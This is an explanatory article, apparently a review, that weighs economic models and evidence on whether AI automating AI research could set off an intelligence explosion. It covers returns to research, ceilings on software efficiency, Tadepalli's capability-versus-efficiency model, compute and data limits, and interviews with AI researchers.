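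The projection assumes that AI has already automated all AI research, that r stays at these levels, and that nothing else slows the research. Full automation is still some way off. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They think the productivity gains are still too small to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

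The value of λ is also doubtful. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although Chan and colleagues expect large teams to duplicate each other's work. Many economic models use a λ of at most 1. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed the same, β would be about 0.5, and a tenfold increase in pace would take 17 doublings and about 32 months. The historical record is a poor guide to which value is right, because when the number of researchers and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. The 1.5-year figure is therefore even less certain than r.

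Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly during the period Ho and Whitfill studied, so some gains they credited to researchers may have depended on larger computers. This would make their estimates too high for a future in which computing power stays fixed. They measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses researchers in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, which could make r too low.

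### What happens to r near a limit

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI cannot improve forever. The height of the limit affects how much progress can accelerate before then. A tenfold increase in pace after 8.5 doublings requires 2.6 orders of magnitude of room for improvement, so progress cannot accelerate that much if only 2 remain. With λ = 0.7, the same increase would require 5.1 orders of magnitude.

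How r falls can matter as much as where the limit is. Suppose r starts at 1.4 and β stays at 1, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^(r−1). If r stays at 1.4 until AI reaches the limit, the pace keeps rising until then. If r instead falls by an equal amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, the pace peaks when r passes 1, after 29% of the doublings.

| Room left at full automation | Fastest pace if r stays at 1.4 | Fastest pace if r falls steadily |
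|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs | 1.6 times the starting pace | 1.07 times |
| 2 OOMs | 6 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 OOMs | 63,000 times | 5 times |

The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a distant limit does not guarantee extreme acceleration. If good ideas run out gradually, progress could begin to slow with most of the possible improvement still to be made.

If algorithmic improvements run out suddenly, past progress may give little warning. Ord describes the standard equation for growth towards a ceiling, in which the growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. Growth is 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling when A is 1% of K, and 10% slower when A is 10% of K, so a developer whose software had reached a tenth of its maximum efficiency would hardly notice the limit.

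Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, ran simulations that treated the distance to the limit as one of the uncertain inputs. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. To estimate the limit, they asked people how much more efficient than the brain AI software could become, then had others review the answers. In an online discussion of the work, one author called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the simulations should allow a much wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But if the range also extended further down, small explosions would become more likely too, so the results depend on an uncertain estimate of how much better than the brain software can be.

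### Growth that never becomes infinite

If r stays above 1, the doubling times in the standard equations shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about 19 months with Chan and colleagues' numbers. Nobody who uses such models expects this to happen, and Chan and colleagues say the models break down at that point. But it is unclear from the equations when they stop being a useful guide.

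Ord argues that they go wrong partly because they treat improvement as continuous. A developer has to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next one. He calls the time each round takes the generation time.

Suppose each round adds A² to the current efficiency A. Starting from 2, the series is 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, which multiplies A by the same factor each time, but A is still finite after any number of rounds. If every round takes at least a month, A never becomes infinite. If A instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per round, it would reach infinity halfway through the first round.

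Infinite growth requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which automated researchers double the speed of computers, and so their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, for example because factories need that long to make new chips, the acceleration ends after about four years and the speed then doubles once a month. That is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth.

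Ord thinks a similar sequence is plausible for AI. Progress would accelerate while machines took over more of the work and shortened each round, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off near some ceiling. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year and pose many of the same dangers as continued acceleration.

A measure of ability can grow without limit while a system only approaches perfection, as with Hutter's rescaled chess scores. Ord makes this point about the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon became infinite, the model would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack other abilities, such as creativity.

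### Why many weak researchers may not replace a strong one

The models so far treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

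Tadepalli distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. When only efficiency improves, the automated tasks need almost no computation, but people still have to do the rest, which limits the pace of the whole project. When only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow. If the numbers of computers and human researchers are fixed, explosive progress requires both capability and efficiency to improve.

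Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do and L the amount of research people could do alone. Even with unlimited computation, total research capacity cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61. If AI could do half of all research tasks, capacity could then rise at most about sixfold. If nothing could make up for a neglected task (σ = 0), it could only double.

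This gives two versions of r, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares recent growth in software efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) with growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). Efficiency therefore doubles about 1.33 times a year and research staff about 1.24 times, so r is 1.33/1.24 ≈ 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The central estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli bases it on METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests. If research tasks have similar lengths, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. But these tasks may be a poor guide to all the work in an AI laboratory, particularly decisions that are hard to turn into tests.

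Both versions of r exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from sparse, noisy data. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. The efficiency figure combines four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the gains that do not depend on scale, about 2.6-fold over 11 years. On that estimate alone, r for efficiency would be about 0.1, so progress on fixed hardware would fade quickly.

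The model leaves out some ways AI could speed up research. It includes only tasks people can already do, so it treats an AI much better than any human at choosing research directions as merely a more efficient worker. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the work, so it is unsuitable for predicting what happens after full automation.

### Experiments, data and training time

Researchers need computers for experiments as well as for running AI. Tadepalli's model leaves out this need, and Chan and colleagues find the evidence on it mixed. They report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

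Suppose a developer has enough computing power to run 100 experiments a month, each using 1% of the computation in its largest training run. Better algorithms make both the experiments and the full training run more effective. If a useful experiment still has to be 1% as large as the run it informs, the developer can run only 100 a month, whether it has a thousand human researchers or 20 million automated ones. The automated researchers could, however, choose better experiments.

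Small experiments may be enough if researchers can use them to predict what will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues point out that such extrapolation already works in some cases and could improve. However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, so a small test can greatly understate the benefit of a good idea. If many future improvements behave the same way, a shortage of computers could hold back a vast automated workforce long before it reached any limit on software.

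Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can make up for this by producing their own attempts and learning from the ones that pass a quick check. Biology often doesn't allow quick checks, so AI might improve rapidly at programming but much more slowly at drug design.

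Training runs also take time, and the largest can last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. To keep up that pace, developers would have to get several doublings out of each run, use much shorter runs, or keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch. All three are possible, but there is no direct evidence of how far developers could take them.

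These obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but they would not necessarily stop AI from passing the human level. Companies can build more data centres, run more experiments and collect more data, although this takes longer than copying software.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in 5. One researcher at a leading AI company saw no necessary limit except perhaps data, which would determine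 how far self-improvement could go.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers may have better evidence, since they see new systems before the public does, but they also work for companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress. Several academics said their field rewards scepticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can harm a career. Either group could be biased, so their disagreement is weak evidence about which is right.

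The sample and timing of the interviews add uncertainty. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many participants had published on related subjects or came through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews also took place before the rapid increase in automated work that Anthropic reported in 2026.

Fifteen participants separated carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. One doctoral student said that a few ideas matter far more than the rest and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise them in advance.

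If they are right, choosing what to work on could be one of the last parts of AI research to need people. Suppose choosing projects made up a tenth of the work and AI could do everything else. Under Tadepalli's formula, research capacity could then rise at most about 370-fold if σ = 0.61, but only tenfold if no amount of other work could make up for a poor choice of project.
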